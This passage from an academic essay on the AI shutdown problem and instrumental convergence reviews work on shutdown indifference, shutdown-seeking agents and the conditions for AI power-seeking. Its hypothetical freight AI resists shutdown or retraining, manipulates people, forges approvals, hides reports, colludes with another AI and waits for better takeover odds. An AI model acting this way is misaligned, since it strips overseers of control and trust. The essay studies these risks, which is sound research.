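- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system evolves.

One approach is to give the AI two scales of value, one for its normal work and one for being shut down, and let a button determine which applies. Suppose the freight AI expects to achieve 100 on its normal scale if nobody presses the button, and 50 on its shutdown scale if somebody does. Once someone presses the button, the AI shuts down willingly. Before that, it prefers 100 to 50, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 150, the AI has a reason to make someone press it, perhaps by frightening them. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, explain that Soares and colleagues worried about this kind of manipulation and tried to make the AI exactly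 indifferent to whether anyone presses the button.

To do that, the designers add a correction of 50 to the value of shutdown, so that shutting down and carrying on are both worth 100. The correction has to change with the AI's prospects. If the AI wins a contract that raises the value of carrying on to 110, a fixed correction would again give it a reason to protect itself. Even a perfect correction only removes the AI's reasons to interfere with the button, and gives it no reason to maintain the button. If the button broke and repairing it meant delivering one fewer parcel, the AI would deliver the parcel. It would also have no reason to make any new AI it built equally indifferent. So it could fail the last two conditions even with no incentive to avoid shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson add that it would be hard to train an AI to balance the two scales so precisely.

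### Why useful agents care about the button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that these difficulties are not specific to one design. In the basic case, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one, and that the freight AI again values carrying on at 100 and shutdown at 50. Leaving the button alone is then worth 75, trying to prevent a press 95 and trying to cause one 55.

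One theorem shows that many agents will try to control whether their shutdown button is pressed, even if they do not maximise expected utility. The theorem assumes six weaker conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and has no aversion to interfering with the button as such. An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers to keep running, or to cause one if it prefers to shut down.

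An agent with no preference either way could leave the button alone, but another theorem shows that an agent with *complete* preferences would rarely be in that position. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal, so that any improvement to one would break the tie. Thornley imagines such an agent that prefers discovering more facts to fewer. It can have a short life or a long one and discover from zero to five facts in either, which gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. Each short life can tie with at most one long life, so there are at most six ties, and the agent has a preference in the other 30 or more pairs.

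Resisting shutdown takes time and resources that the agent could spend on its goal, but the remaining theorem shows that the agent will sometimes resist anyway. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. It would then give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown tonight, if that let it discover the 101. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to stay on, and people want patient agents because a lot of useful work takes time to produce results.

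Developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that they could rely on this. An agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, and still build a decoy button, make threats or get another agent to interfere. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it when it has an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad, who is more optimistic about how AI systems generalise, argues that a model that won't steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if its training never involved albino snakes. That is plausible for theft, which is a familiar concept, but it is harder to say what counts as resisting shutdown. An agent might avoid shutdown by pleasing its user, which is its job, or by manipulating the user, which is not, and people may disagree about which of these it is doing.

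Thorstad's main objection is that the theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's preferences because it is evidence that carrying on might do harm, and because it turns resistance into disobedience, which the agent may dislike. Suppose an urgent request convinces the freight AI that there is a 10% chance that carrying on would cause a disaster worth −1,000. Carrying on is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the AI would rather shut down.

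This is a good reply for an agent that gives some weight to what people want. An agent that cared only about punctuality would take the request only as a sign that it needed to act soon. Thorstad says that anyone who expects such an agent needs to argue for it, and that an imperfectly aligned AI is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. But a board might want to shut down its freight AI just because it costs too much, and the AI would have no reason to take that as a warning of disaster. An agent that obeys requests may also have a reason to avoid receiving them, for example by hiding what it does.

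### Agents that do not care how long they run

Thornley's own solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up complete preferences and train agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent might prefer a short life with more paperclips to a short life with fewer, but it would have no preference between any short life and any long one, however many paperclips each contained. Thornley compares this to preferring mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, while having no preference between pistachio and either of them.

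In practice, an agent can't choose exactly how long it will run. It can only make some lengths more likely than others, and Thornley argues that an agent with these preferences will not pay to do that. Somebody who doesn't mind which flavour they get won't bribe the ice cream seller to make one flavour more likely. In Thornley's main example, an agent that only wants paperclips can either allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it:

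| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares allowing shutdown with resisting it separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown. The main attraction of the proposal is that the agent does this even though its goal is badly misaligned, so developers would not have to get its other preferences right to keep it from resisting.

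The agent might still block shutdown by accident, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient place. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut it down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. A harder case arises if surviving after resisting would show the agent that it was more powerful than it had thought. It might then expect ten paperclips from late shutdown instead of two. In that case, resisting is better if shutdown is late and worse if it is early, so the simple comparison does not settle whether the agent would resist.

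To make such agents useful, Thornley has them decide these mixed cases by adding up an option's value over the possible lengths, without weighting each length by how likely the option makes it. This lets an agent make long-term investments, but in the difficult case it favours resisting, because 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 3. Thornley expects the agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, and therefore to have almost no chance of succeeding. This is less reassuring if the agent is unsure whether a single command would disable the button, since trying the command would take almost no effort and might work.

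Thorstad objects that Thornley's proposal has a high "safety tax", meaning that it gives up too much performance for the safety it provides. An agent should sometimes keep running because it could do more good. In a game where pressing a button lets the agent play for longer, Thornley's agent would choose between the short and long games at random, even if the long one offered vastly more coins. The objection is strongest for an AI that has to look after itself, such as one on a spacecraft. A freight company would lose much less, because it can decide how long to run its AI.

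In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried the training method on simple agents. An agent plays the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds, and gets less reward for choosing a game length it has already chosen often. For example, if it chose the long game in the first two rounds, a coin might give 90% of its normal reward in a third long game and 111% in a short one. Since the agent can't remember its choices, its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then play well.

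Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to larger neural networks and a language model, using games that had not appeared in training. They measured neutrality, which is highest when the agent chooses each game length equally often. The two kinds of game-playing agent scored 0.75 and 0.77, and the language model scored 0.96. The game-playing agents also collected 74% and 75% of the available coins, 11% and 18% better than agents with ordinary training, and the language model collected all of them. The coin percentages count only the coins available in the game length the agent chose, so they leave out the loss that concerns Thorstad.

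*Towards shutdownable agents*, a LessWrong post by the same researchers, describes a more demanding test in which two language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. It also almost eliminated cases in which paying was the most likely choice. But an agent that fits Thornley's theory should never pay for this, so the training still falls far short of that standard. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explores combining incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game, by having people send a shutdown instruction along with information about what they want.

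### AI that wants to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson propose making shutdown the AI's only final goal. Its designers would make the AI useful by making shutdown hard to reach and offering it in exchange for work. For example, they could keep the shutdown button in a safe and open the safe once the AI had finished its tasks. If the AI learned to hack the lock, it would use that dangerous skill to switch itself off, which would also alert the designers to the skill.

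Goldstein and Robinson's proposal uses instrumental convergence to make AI safer by giving the AI the final goal of being shut down, so that its work becomes a means to that goal. The AI can fully achieve this goal. Once shut down, it can't keep checking whether it has succeeded, unlike Bostrom's paperclip-maker, which can recount its paperclips forever. They also think that shutdown is much easier to define, and to reward in training, than human flourishing.

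The main objection, first raised by Soares and colleagues, is that the AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. If the freight AI has to deliver 10,000 parcels to earn its shutdown, it might send a lorry into a river to be shut down sooner. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could learn from such failures and make misbehaviour less rewarding, perhaps by responding with a slow shutdown that first keeps the AI running with too little computing power to do anything. They also think such failures are relatively safe, because people can always end them by shutting the AI down, which is its goal.

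That is reasonable if the AI's threats are small and its owners can act quickly. It is less reassuring if the most effective threat is very harmful, or if the AI doubts that its owners will keep their side of the bargain. Goldstein and Robinson discuss an AI that fears it will get only one attempt at shutdown and might therefore disempower people first, though they think a straightforward attempt would usually be more reliable. They also mention an AI that regards all its copies as parts of itself and would try to destroy them too. Even if none of this happened, the owners might find it hard to keep the AI working, though they could easily stop it.

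### Whether rational agents protect their goals

Retraining can be a bigger threat to an AI's goal than shutdown, because a retrained AI may work against what it used to want. Omohundro and Bostrom therefore expected agents to protect their goals, and Gallow found a bias towards preserving desires even when those desires are random. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

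To be instrumentally rational, an agent has to take the means to its goals. Suppose the freight AI works to deliver parcels on time until noon, when it drops that goal and starts to care about saving fuel instead. If it then lets parcels arrive late, it isn't being irrational, because it has never failed to take the means to a goal it still had. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They deny only that an agent is irrational if it drops the goal.

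The best reply is that an agent can often foresee the change. Suppose the board announces on Monday that it will retrain the AI on Friday. The AI expects 90% of parcels to arrive on time if it prevents the retraining and 70% if it doesn't. It still has its old goal until Friday, so if it could block the retraining easily and safely but does nothing, it seems to neglect that goal as early as Monday. Southan, Ward and Semler could answer that an AI which lets the retraining go ahead has already given up its goal. But that wouldn't explain why it gave up the goal on Monday, before anyone had changed anything.

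Another objection, from a reader of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on LessWrong, is that the dispute is only about the word "goal". In the reader's view, the agents to worry about are those that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Someone who cares that way would refuse a pill that made them enjoy killing, whether or not taking it would be irrational.

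Because of the timing problem, we can't conclude that an AI will protect its goals just because it is rational. Whether it will depends on how it chooses its actions. If it judges each plan by how well the plan serves its present goal in the long run, it will judge retraining to be a bad plan and try to avoid it. If its goals only guide the task it is working on, it may never compare a future in which it keeps them with one in which it doesn't. People behave in both ways, since they let old ambitions lapse without a struggle, but most parents would fight hard against anything that would stop them from loving their children.

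### Goals that make deference stable

Bostrom warned that an AI with a fixed, open-ended goal for the world would defer to humans only as long as doing so served that goal. An AI with a short task has much less reason to resist, particularly if nothing that happens after a set deadline counts toward the task. Even then, the AI has some reason to resist until the deadline, and Goldstein and Robinson note that an agent unsure of the time may carry on after it.

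Thornley's agents and shutdown-seeking agents would be easier to switch off, but not necessarily easier to correct. An agent that has no preference between running for a long time and running for a short time may still want to avoid retraining, since retraining needn't change how long it runs. Thornley deliberately addresses only shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their AI may resist losing its desire to shut down, since it would then be less likely to shut down.

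An AI whose goal is to serve its principals may accept both shutdown and changes of goal, depending on exactly what it has learned to want. Suppose the board wants growth when it trains the freight AI, and later comes to care more about safety. If the AI learned to want growth, it has a reason to resist retraining. If it learned to want whatever the board wants at the time, retraining helps it pursue that. But the AI will defer in this way only as long as it thinks the board's instructions are a better guide to what the board wants than the AI's own judgement. In the off-switch game, this condition fails when the robot becomes too confident.

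An AI that valued the board's authority for its own sake could defer even when it was sure the board was wrong, provided it valued that authority more than whatever it expected to lose by deferring. Its other goals would also have to be limited, to avoid what Thorstad calls rapid swamping. And it would have to care about how the board reached its decisions as well as about obeying them, because an AI that never disobeys an instruction can still gain a great deal by influencing which instructions it gets.

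## When an agent would gain by controlling the people it serves

Principals can switch an AI off and change its goals, but the AI can gain many other kinds of power, such as a better map of the road network, without its principals losing anything. The Rivalry premise is that for an AI with principals, gaining power means gaining it over them. Whether this is true therefore depends on what the AI needs and who has it. The Opportunity premise is that trying to gain power over them will be worth the risks, which depends a great deal on how well the AI is already doing.

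### When the principals are in the way

*The Veto Variable* treats people's ability to intervene as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goal. Suppose the freight AI begins a two-year expansion that is worth 1 if completed and nothing otherwise, and each quarter the board has a 5% chance of cancelling it. The AI then has about a 66% chance of completing it (0.95⁸). The odds would be the same if it were expanding a hospital or a casino.

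Scarcity can also force the AI and the people it serves to compete for power. If the company has £10 million to spend, and the AI wants depots while the shareholders want dividends, every pound spent on depots leaves less for dividends.

But a board also helps the AI. Suppose its credit and legal standing double the value of the expansion. Without the board, the AI would be certain to complete the expansion, but it would be worth only 0.5. With the board, the AI can expect 0.66 even after allowing for vetoes, so it does better keeping the board. If it could get most of that help elsewhere and complete an expansion worth 0.8 by itself, it would gain by removing the veto.

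Some of what principals provide depends on their being free and competent. In the off-switch game, the owner's veto was useful to the robot because it stopped bad actions, and a robot that controlled the veto would have only its own judgment to rely on. A bank may also lend to a company with an independent board but refuse if the AI controls the board. These benefits shrink as the AI gets better than its directors at everything they do. A very capable AI might gain most by keeping the directors and controlling their decisions, since they would then formally approve whatever it proposed.

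*Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* argues that an AI with almost any unintended aim would benefit from making sure that nobody can turn it off and from controlling the whole world. The veto argument supports only the first claim. *Power seeking* gives a reason to be careful about the second. It applies the worry only to AI that plans, in William James's sense of varying the means to reach a fixed end, and holds that an agent's planning abilities should influence which instruments it seeks. A system that plans routes could obviously use more lorries, but it would have a use for directors who obey it only if it could also plan what to do with them.

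### What an attempt requires

*When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the conditions that must hold for an AI to "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in harmful ways that nobody intended. These conditions concern the AI's agency, motivation and incentives.

The AI has to be able to search for plans and choose among them, and its behaviour in the case at hand has to come from that search. A language model might be able to write a good plan without its own output resulting from one. The AI also has to carry out the plan it chooses, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. And it has to think of the rogue plan. Someone sent to fetch coffee doesn't normally consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would immediately reject the idea if they did. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* contrasts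 this with a sociopath who would feel no guilt about robbing an elderly neighbour and would find the plan very attractive, but never thinks of it.

The motivation condition requires the AI to care at least a little about results in the world, and about results far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish some code might find extra computing power useful but may not have time to hack into any. Carlsmith expects developers to build AI that roughly meets the conditions on agency and motivation, because they want systems that can do things like run a company. The time horizon is the least certain of these conditions. Helping a company grow over five years requires a long horizon, but Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI that plans over an unlimited future.

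The conditions on incentives are where Carlsmith thinks the usual argument is weakest. An AI that meets the others still has to prefer its best rogue option to its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and take about $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she has to leave the country and live under another name. Her decision depends on the following:

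- Satisfaction: how much she likes her present job and salary.
- Ambition: how much she wants $10 million that she can spend only as a fugitive.
- Inhibition: how much she minds lying and stealing.
- Failure aversion: how much she fears getting caught.
- The chance of success, here 50%.

The usefulness of $10 million to her is only part of the second item, and even that part depends on what kind of success is available. Carlsmith points out that somebody who would happily accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom may not want one they can conquer only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An agent may also have other goals that taking power would interfere with. Suppose it wants to make one paperclip and spend the week with its family. It could take over the world and use the resources to check the paperclip repeatedly, but staying home and being slightly less sure about the paperclip seems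 better, because the takeover would keep it away for a month.

### What cooperation is worth

In a simple model, success in gaining control is worth 1 to the AI, failure is worth 0, and continued cooperation is worth *v*. If an attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, its expected value is *p*, so the AI does better by trying only if *p* is greater than *v*. An AI that gets 60% of what it wants by cooperating (*v* = 0.6) needs a better than 60% chance of success, while one that gets 5% needs only a better than 5% chance.

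Now suppose the AI dislikes the act itself and so loses an amount *c* whether or not the attempt succeeds. It then expects to gain from an attempt only if *p* is greater than *v* + *c*. Failure may also have negative value for the AI, or it may do the AI very little harm.

| What else matters to the AI | Chance of success needed if *v* = 0.6 | Chance needed if *v* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 5% |
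| A mild aversion to the act (*c* = 0.2) | 80% | 25% |
| A strong aversion to the act (*c* = 0.5) | it never tries | 55% |
| No aversion, but failure is worth −1 | 80% | 52.5% |
| No aversion, and after failing it carries on as before | any chance | any chance |

The contented AI is much easier to deter. A strong aversion stops it completely, while the AI that gets little from cooperation will still try if the odds are slightly better than even. The last row is the most worrying because an AI that can fail without anyone noticing or responding risks nothing by trying. Its principals depend entirely on its aversion to the act.

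The likely size of *v* depends on the AI's goal. If the freight AI cares only about punctuality, *v* is about 0.74, as it was when the AI considered forging a director's approval. If it wants to deliver as many parcels as possible, without limit, *v* may be tiny, because one company delivers very few parcels compared with the number an AI could deliver using a planet's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument relies on open-ended preferences like this. One reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guessed that the best peaceful option would be worth close to zero to such an AI, because its values would hardly overlap with ours.

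The same reader pointed out that the model leaves out the AI's option to wait. An AI with a 30% chance of success and a *v* of 0.6 will not attempt a takeover today, but it may choose work that looks harmless and gradually improves its chances. Waiting is riskier if the board plans to replace the AI next month. Cooperation is then worth little to the AI and it will soon lose its opportunity, so it may attempt a takeover now despite a poor chance of success.

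### Easy and non-easy power-seeking

Carlsmith calls power-seeking *easy* if an attempt would very probably succeed, and *non-easy* if it has a real chance of success but could well fail. Saying that an AI "can" take control doesn't distinguish between the two. Many people could rob their local chemist's shop and possibly get away with it, but the risk of failure affects whether they try.

Classic arguments about AI risk assume a superintelligent AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Carlsmith shows that this greatly simplifies the AI's decision. The risk of failure hardly matters because the AI is almost certain to succeed, and its inhibitions matter little because it has so many routes to choose from. Suppose the freight AI would mind forging a signature (*c* = 0.5) and lying to a director (*c* = 0.2), but would hardly mind leaving a line out of a report (*c* = 0.01). If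 leaving out the line is enough to get control, its objections to forgery and lying don't protect the board. The AI then needs only a slight preference for being in charge. With a 99% chance of success and almost no aversion to the chosen route, it would make the attempt even if cooperation gave it 95% of what it wanted.

Crude safeguards are more useful when power is not easy to gain. If an AI could gain it only by forgery and lying, training the AI to be averse to the most obvious kinds of deception might be enough, even if its idea of deception is not quite ours. Carlsmith calls this *motivation control*. He uses *option control* for changing what the AI is able to do or what it gains by doing it. Societies use both to prevent crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult. Neither has to be perfect. In the table, an aversion of 0.2 and any safeguard that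 keeps the chance of success below 80% are together enough to stop the contented AI.

Other AI systems make takeover harder for any single one. Carlsmith notes that when the first superintelligent AI arrives, slightly weaker systems will already be working on security and watching for misbehaviour. Suppose the freight AI can succeed only if the company's auditing AI helps, and the two would share the gains equally. Success is then worth 0.5 to each, so an AI with a *v* of 0.6 would refuse even if success were certain. But two systems with a *v* of 0.05 might well agree, especially if they are copies of one model with similar goals. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about avoiding a single all-powerful AI, but expects that developers will by default reach a point where humanity's position depends on several powerful systems not seeking power, separately or together.

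Carlsmith also separates *local* vulnerability, in which an AI could get its way on something limited, from *global* vulnerability, in which it could permanently disempower humanity. Vulnerability would be local if an AI could manipulate its own training to stop anyone from changing its values, but could not escape or take over anything else. The claim that capable AI tends to seek control over its principals requires only local vulnerability.

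### Conflict without destruction

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argued in *AI Survival Stories* that if AI becomes extremely powerful, humanity can survive only if the AI's goals keep it from destroying us or if we can reliably detect and disable AI with the goal of destroying us. "Destroying" humanity includes leaving people alive but unable to make meaningful choices, so the argument is partly about control. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that they give no strong reason to doubt that the AI's goals would keep us safe.

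Svarc thinks that anyone who predicts that AI will destroy humanity should explain how, as we would expect of someone who made the same prediction about countries. Countries have long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but we don't conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. We expect an explanation that refers to, say, nuclear weapons and the psychology of those who control them. The convergence thesis doesn't provide such an explanation for AI, because it leaves open how much power an agent will pursue and what it will sacrifice to get it. A father needs some resources and influence to look after his children, but it does not follow that more power is always in his interests. Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues would need a much stronger thesis to support their conclusion. Under this thesis, which Svarc calls *Instrumental Power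 Risk*, an AI with any of a wide range of plausible goals has the best chance of achieving everything it cares about, all things considered, if it pursues power even when doing so destroys humanity.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they meant to show that alignment is less likely to succeed, not to prove that AI would destroy humanity. They sympathize with the point about degrees of power, but see two weaknesses in the comparison with countries. First, countries keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only if each can do the other serious damage. People may be unable to deter AI that is vastly more powerful than they are. Second, the paper covers the next few thousand years, and countries might well cause a catastrophe in that time too.

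The reply about deterrence is good, but it works only if the AI is far stronger than everyone who might oppose it, which amounts to assuming that power-seeking is easy. Deterrence also isn't the only thing that keeps countries from destroying each other. Svarc thinks that very capable AI might have many goals, including deferring to people, avoiding violence and respecting procedures. In the simple model, those goals raise both *v* and *c*, even when nobody can punish the AI. Svarc admits that this is speculation about AI psychology. The claim about principals needs a weaker thesis than Instrumental Power Risk, with "controlling its principals" in place of "destroying humanity". Svarc's objection has less force against that version because controlling a board is much less drastic than destroying humanity.

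Humanity might also survive because some superintelligent AI systems are aligned and hold back the others. In a simple model that Cappelen and colleagues discuss, each system has a 30% chance of being aligned (the figure is only for illustration). With one system, humanity has a 30% chance of keeping everything and a 70% chance of losing everything. With many, about 30% are aligned, and if all the systems bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones secure about 30% of the resources for people. Most people would much prefer a certain 30% to a 30% chance of everything. But the systems may fight, the misaligned ones may find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and the aligned ones may be weaker if making them safe also makes them less capable. Cappelen and colleagues therefore do not say whether one system or many would be safer.

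### Trade, property and fear

A more optimistic argument is that working for what it wants is usually a more efficient way for an AI to get it than taking over. In the discussion under *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Matthew Barnett argued that even for an AI that does not share our values, violent takeover would waste resources and provoke resistance from everyone with something to lose, including other AI systems. An AI that wanted paperclips could instead campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a huge number of them. Barnett added that if living among powerful agents with different values gave everyone good reason to seize power, we would see far more attempts than we do. Even an easy takeover would be irrational if it left the AI with one fewer paperclip than trading would.

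Another reader replied that assuming an easy takeover rules out these costs, and that people should also worry about lawful takeovers. For example, AI might spread an ideology so persuasive that people would willingly give up their food to support a robot economy. Barnett's original argument concerns only violent or unlawful takeovers, and Barnett conceded that it does not address people handing over control peacefully.

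The argument also depends on the AI keeping some of what it earns. The freight AI is the company's property, so it can't own a bank account or sue the board for breaking a promise. Its *v* is whatever the board decides to allow. Cappelen and colleagues think that if developers constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, take everything they produce and frustrate most of their goals, a desire for power or survival is more likely to end in catastrophe. In separate work, Goldstein develops this possibility and suggests estimating the danger by multiplying three probabilities: that the AI seeks power, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe follows if both happen. Illustrative figures of 50%, 40% and 20% give 4%. A few percentage points are enough for Cappelen and colleagues' argument, since they treat convergence as one consideration among several.

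The owners have reasons for fear as well, which can make matters worse. Suppose the company and the AI can each either cooperate or strike first. The company strikes by wiping the AI and installing an obedient replacement, and the AI strikes by taking over the company. These illustrative payoffs give the company's result first:

| | AI cooperates | AI strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
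| **Company strikes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI cooperates, the company gets 4 by striking and 3 by cooperating. If the AI strikes, the company gets 1 by striking back and 0 by cooperating. The company therefore does better by striking in either case, and so does the AI. Both strike and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising to cooperate doesn't solve it, because neither side can enforce the other's promise.

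One remedy is to let the AI make binding contracts and own property, so that both sides can profit from years of peaceful trade. If that raises the value of mutual cooperation to 6 for each side, neither gains by striking a partner that cooperates, because the striker gets only 4. But a side that expects to be struck still does better by striking too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible, but each side still has to trust the other not to strike.

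Property could also make the AI more dangerous. An AI that owns nothing might have a *v* of 0.05 and a 3% chance of a successful takeover, so it does not try. If property raises its *v* to 0.6 but also pays for lawyers, computers and allies that raise its chance of success to 70%, that chance now exceeds *v* and the AI has a reason to try. If the company has to honour a contract with its AI, the board may no longer be able to switch the AI off whenever it wants, and would then lose some of the control it was trying to protect. Trade will not help for long if the AI stops needing anything that people sell.

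Better treatment seems most useful for AI with modest goals and a moderate chance of success. It would do little about AI that is sure to succeed, or about AI with open-ended goals, for which *v* stays low whatever the company offers.

### Knowing more than the principal

The freight AI will also know far more about freight than its board does. Economists have studied this problem for decades with contractors and employees, and in their standard models the better-informed party earns extra money because of what it knows. Suppose a job is worth £200 to a company and costs a contractor either £60 or £100 to do, with equal probability. Only the contractor knows which. If the company offers £100, the contractor always accepts and the company gains £100. If it offers £60, the contractor accepts only half the time, so the company gains £70 on average. The company therefore offers £100, and half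 the time the contractor makes a £40 profit. If the job were worth only £120, the company would do better to offer £60, gaining £30 on average instead of £20, but half the time the job would not get done.

In these models, a principal who knows less than the contractor loses money and some useful work, but not the company. The contractor can only refuse the job or overcharge for it. Greater knowledge is therefore not enough, by itself, to give an agent control over its principal.

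But the models rule out a loss of control by assuming that someone else enforces the contract and the agent can't rewrite it. An AI that writes the report the board uses to judge its work, or that manages the payment system, may be able to change the terms. The models are then little help in predicting how much the AI would take. They still give a board reason to worry less about how much its AI knows than about whether the AI can interfere with the people and systems that check its work.

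### Soldiers, bases and floppy disks

An AI that wanted control over whole countries would eventually have to deal with their armed forces. Steckler, a former US Army company commander, argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that this is much harder than many people who work on AI safety suppose. The paper responds to the idea that rogue AI agents could gain control of an AI company, then of the systems that governments and armies depend on, and finally seize "hard power", meaning military force.

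Such a takeover requires AI with a motive to attempt it, AI that can defeat or deter armies, and people careless enough to let it happen. The AI could take over existing weapons, build its own or persuade armies not to fight, perhaps by threatening their leaders. Steckler finds serious obstacles to taking over existing weapons. The US military has over two million troops and around 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of its equipment, which is physically secure and offline. Steckler's own company had about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most military drones today have human pilots, and even the larger attack drones need crews to launch them.

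Militaries are also slow to change. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the US nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler therefore doubts that the military will soon depend on AI too heavily to give it up, and expects the world to become more alert to the danger in the meantime. Each obstacle could be overcome, but Steckler thinks the chance of overcoming all of them is small.

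That last step is weaker than the details about equipment. The chances of each part of a takeover succeeding may not be independent, because an AI clever enough to manage the first might be very likely to manage the rest. If a takeover needs five things to go right and each has an independent 50% chance, the total chance is about 3%, but if the first has a 50% chance and each of the others then has a 90% chance, the total is about 33%. The AI would also need only one of the three routes to work. Steckler's evidence is strongest against a sudden takeover in the near future, and weaker against a slow one in which armies spend decades replacing their equipment with systems that AI can operate.

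Steckler's case also applies less to smaller takeovers. The freight AI may be able to control its board just by forging a director's approval or hiding a report, without having to defeat an army. The army matters only as the last resort behind the courts and the police, who could help the board recover the company if the directors found out what had happened and still wanted it back.

### Attempts that cannot succeed

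The difficulty of taking control deters an agent only if the agent can recognise it. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, points out that the usual scenarios involve *rational* power-seeking, which requires a plausible chance of success. Taylor thinks a model could instead acquire a tendency to seek power without any further goal, either through reinforcement learning or through persona selection, in which training brings out one of the many characters the model has learned to imitate. Such a model might be very good at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a particular hack would help a larger plan. It could then carry out dangerous actions successfully as part of a plan that has no plausible chance of working.

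Overconfidence would have a similar effect in the simple model. Suppose the freight AI gets a *v* of 0.6 from cooperation and has a 1% chance of gaining control of the company, but believes the chance is 70%. It would try to take control. An AI that wants power for its own sake might try even if it knew the odds, because the attempt appeals to it, as though *c* were negative. Neither AI would gain control for long, but either could do serious damage before failing.

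Taylor concludes that this danger will arrive earlier than the danger from rational power-seeking, because the AI need not be capable of winning. Offering the AI a better deal, or making failure worse for it, helps only if it weighs its prospects reasonably well. Taylor therefore favours more option control, which limits what an AI can do whether or not its plans make sense. Steckler reaches a similar practical conclusion from the opposite direction, arguing that AI safety advocates should concentrate on large-scale harms well short of a takeover, because many of the same measures would also make a takeover less likely. For the freight company, that might mean preventing the AI from changing the payroll system by itself. If it locked the directors out as the first step in a hopeless plan to run the company, they might regain control within a week, but the drivers would have gone unpaid in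 the meantime.

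## Whether real AI systems have goals of the kind the argument needs

An AI has a reason to control its principals only if it has goals that control would serve. The formal models assume such goals. Most of the evidence has to come from how engineers build and train highly capable AI systems, both for the claim that these systems act on goals (Goal-directedness) and for the claim that those goals differ from what the principals want (Divergence).

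### From tools to long-term agents

A system is goal-directed to the extent that it chooses actions for the results it expects and finds another way to achieve those results when something blocks the first. A freight company, for example, could use AI systems that are goal-directed to different degrees.

| Degree | What the freight AI does | What it could gain by controlling the board |
|---|---|---|
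| Tool | Gives a planner the shortest route to Hull, then stops | Nothing |
| Short-task agent | Spends an hour rebooking deliveries after a bridge closes | Very little, because the hour ends before control would help |
| Long-term agent | Works for two years to raise punctuality, choosing its own tasks | Possibly a great deal |
| Expected-utility maximiser | Ranks every option it ever has on one consistent scale | Anything from nothing to a great deal, depending on the scale |

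The convergence argument needs something like the long-term agent, an AI that has the long time horizon Carlsmith describes and keeps pursuing its aim when the board objects. The AI doesn't need perfectly consistent preferences, since people with muddled preferences still plan careers and run companies. Gallow's and Tarsney's models do assume a maximiser, so evidence that real systems aren't maximisers counts more against those models than against the argument.

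A language model that answers one question at a time is a tool, but fairly simple software can turn it into an agent. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes a simulated town called Smallville, in which a language model runs every inhabitant. Each character has a written backstory with a job, relationships and goals. A program records the character's experiences and passes the important ones to the model, which writes a plan for the next day. The goals last because they are stored in a file, so a freight company could have a long-term agent even if nobody had trained the model itself to pursue a goal for two years.

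### The coherence argument

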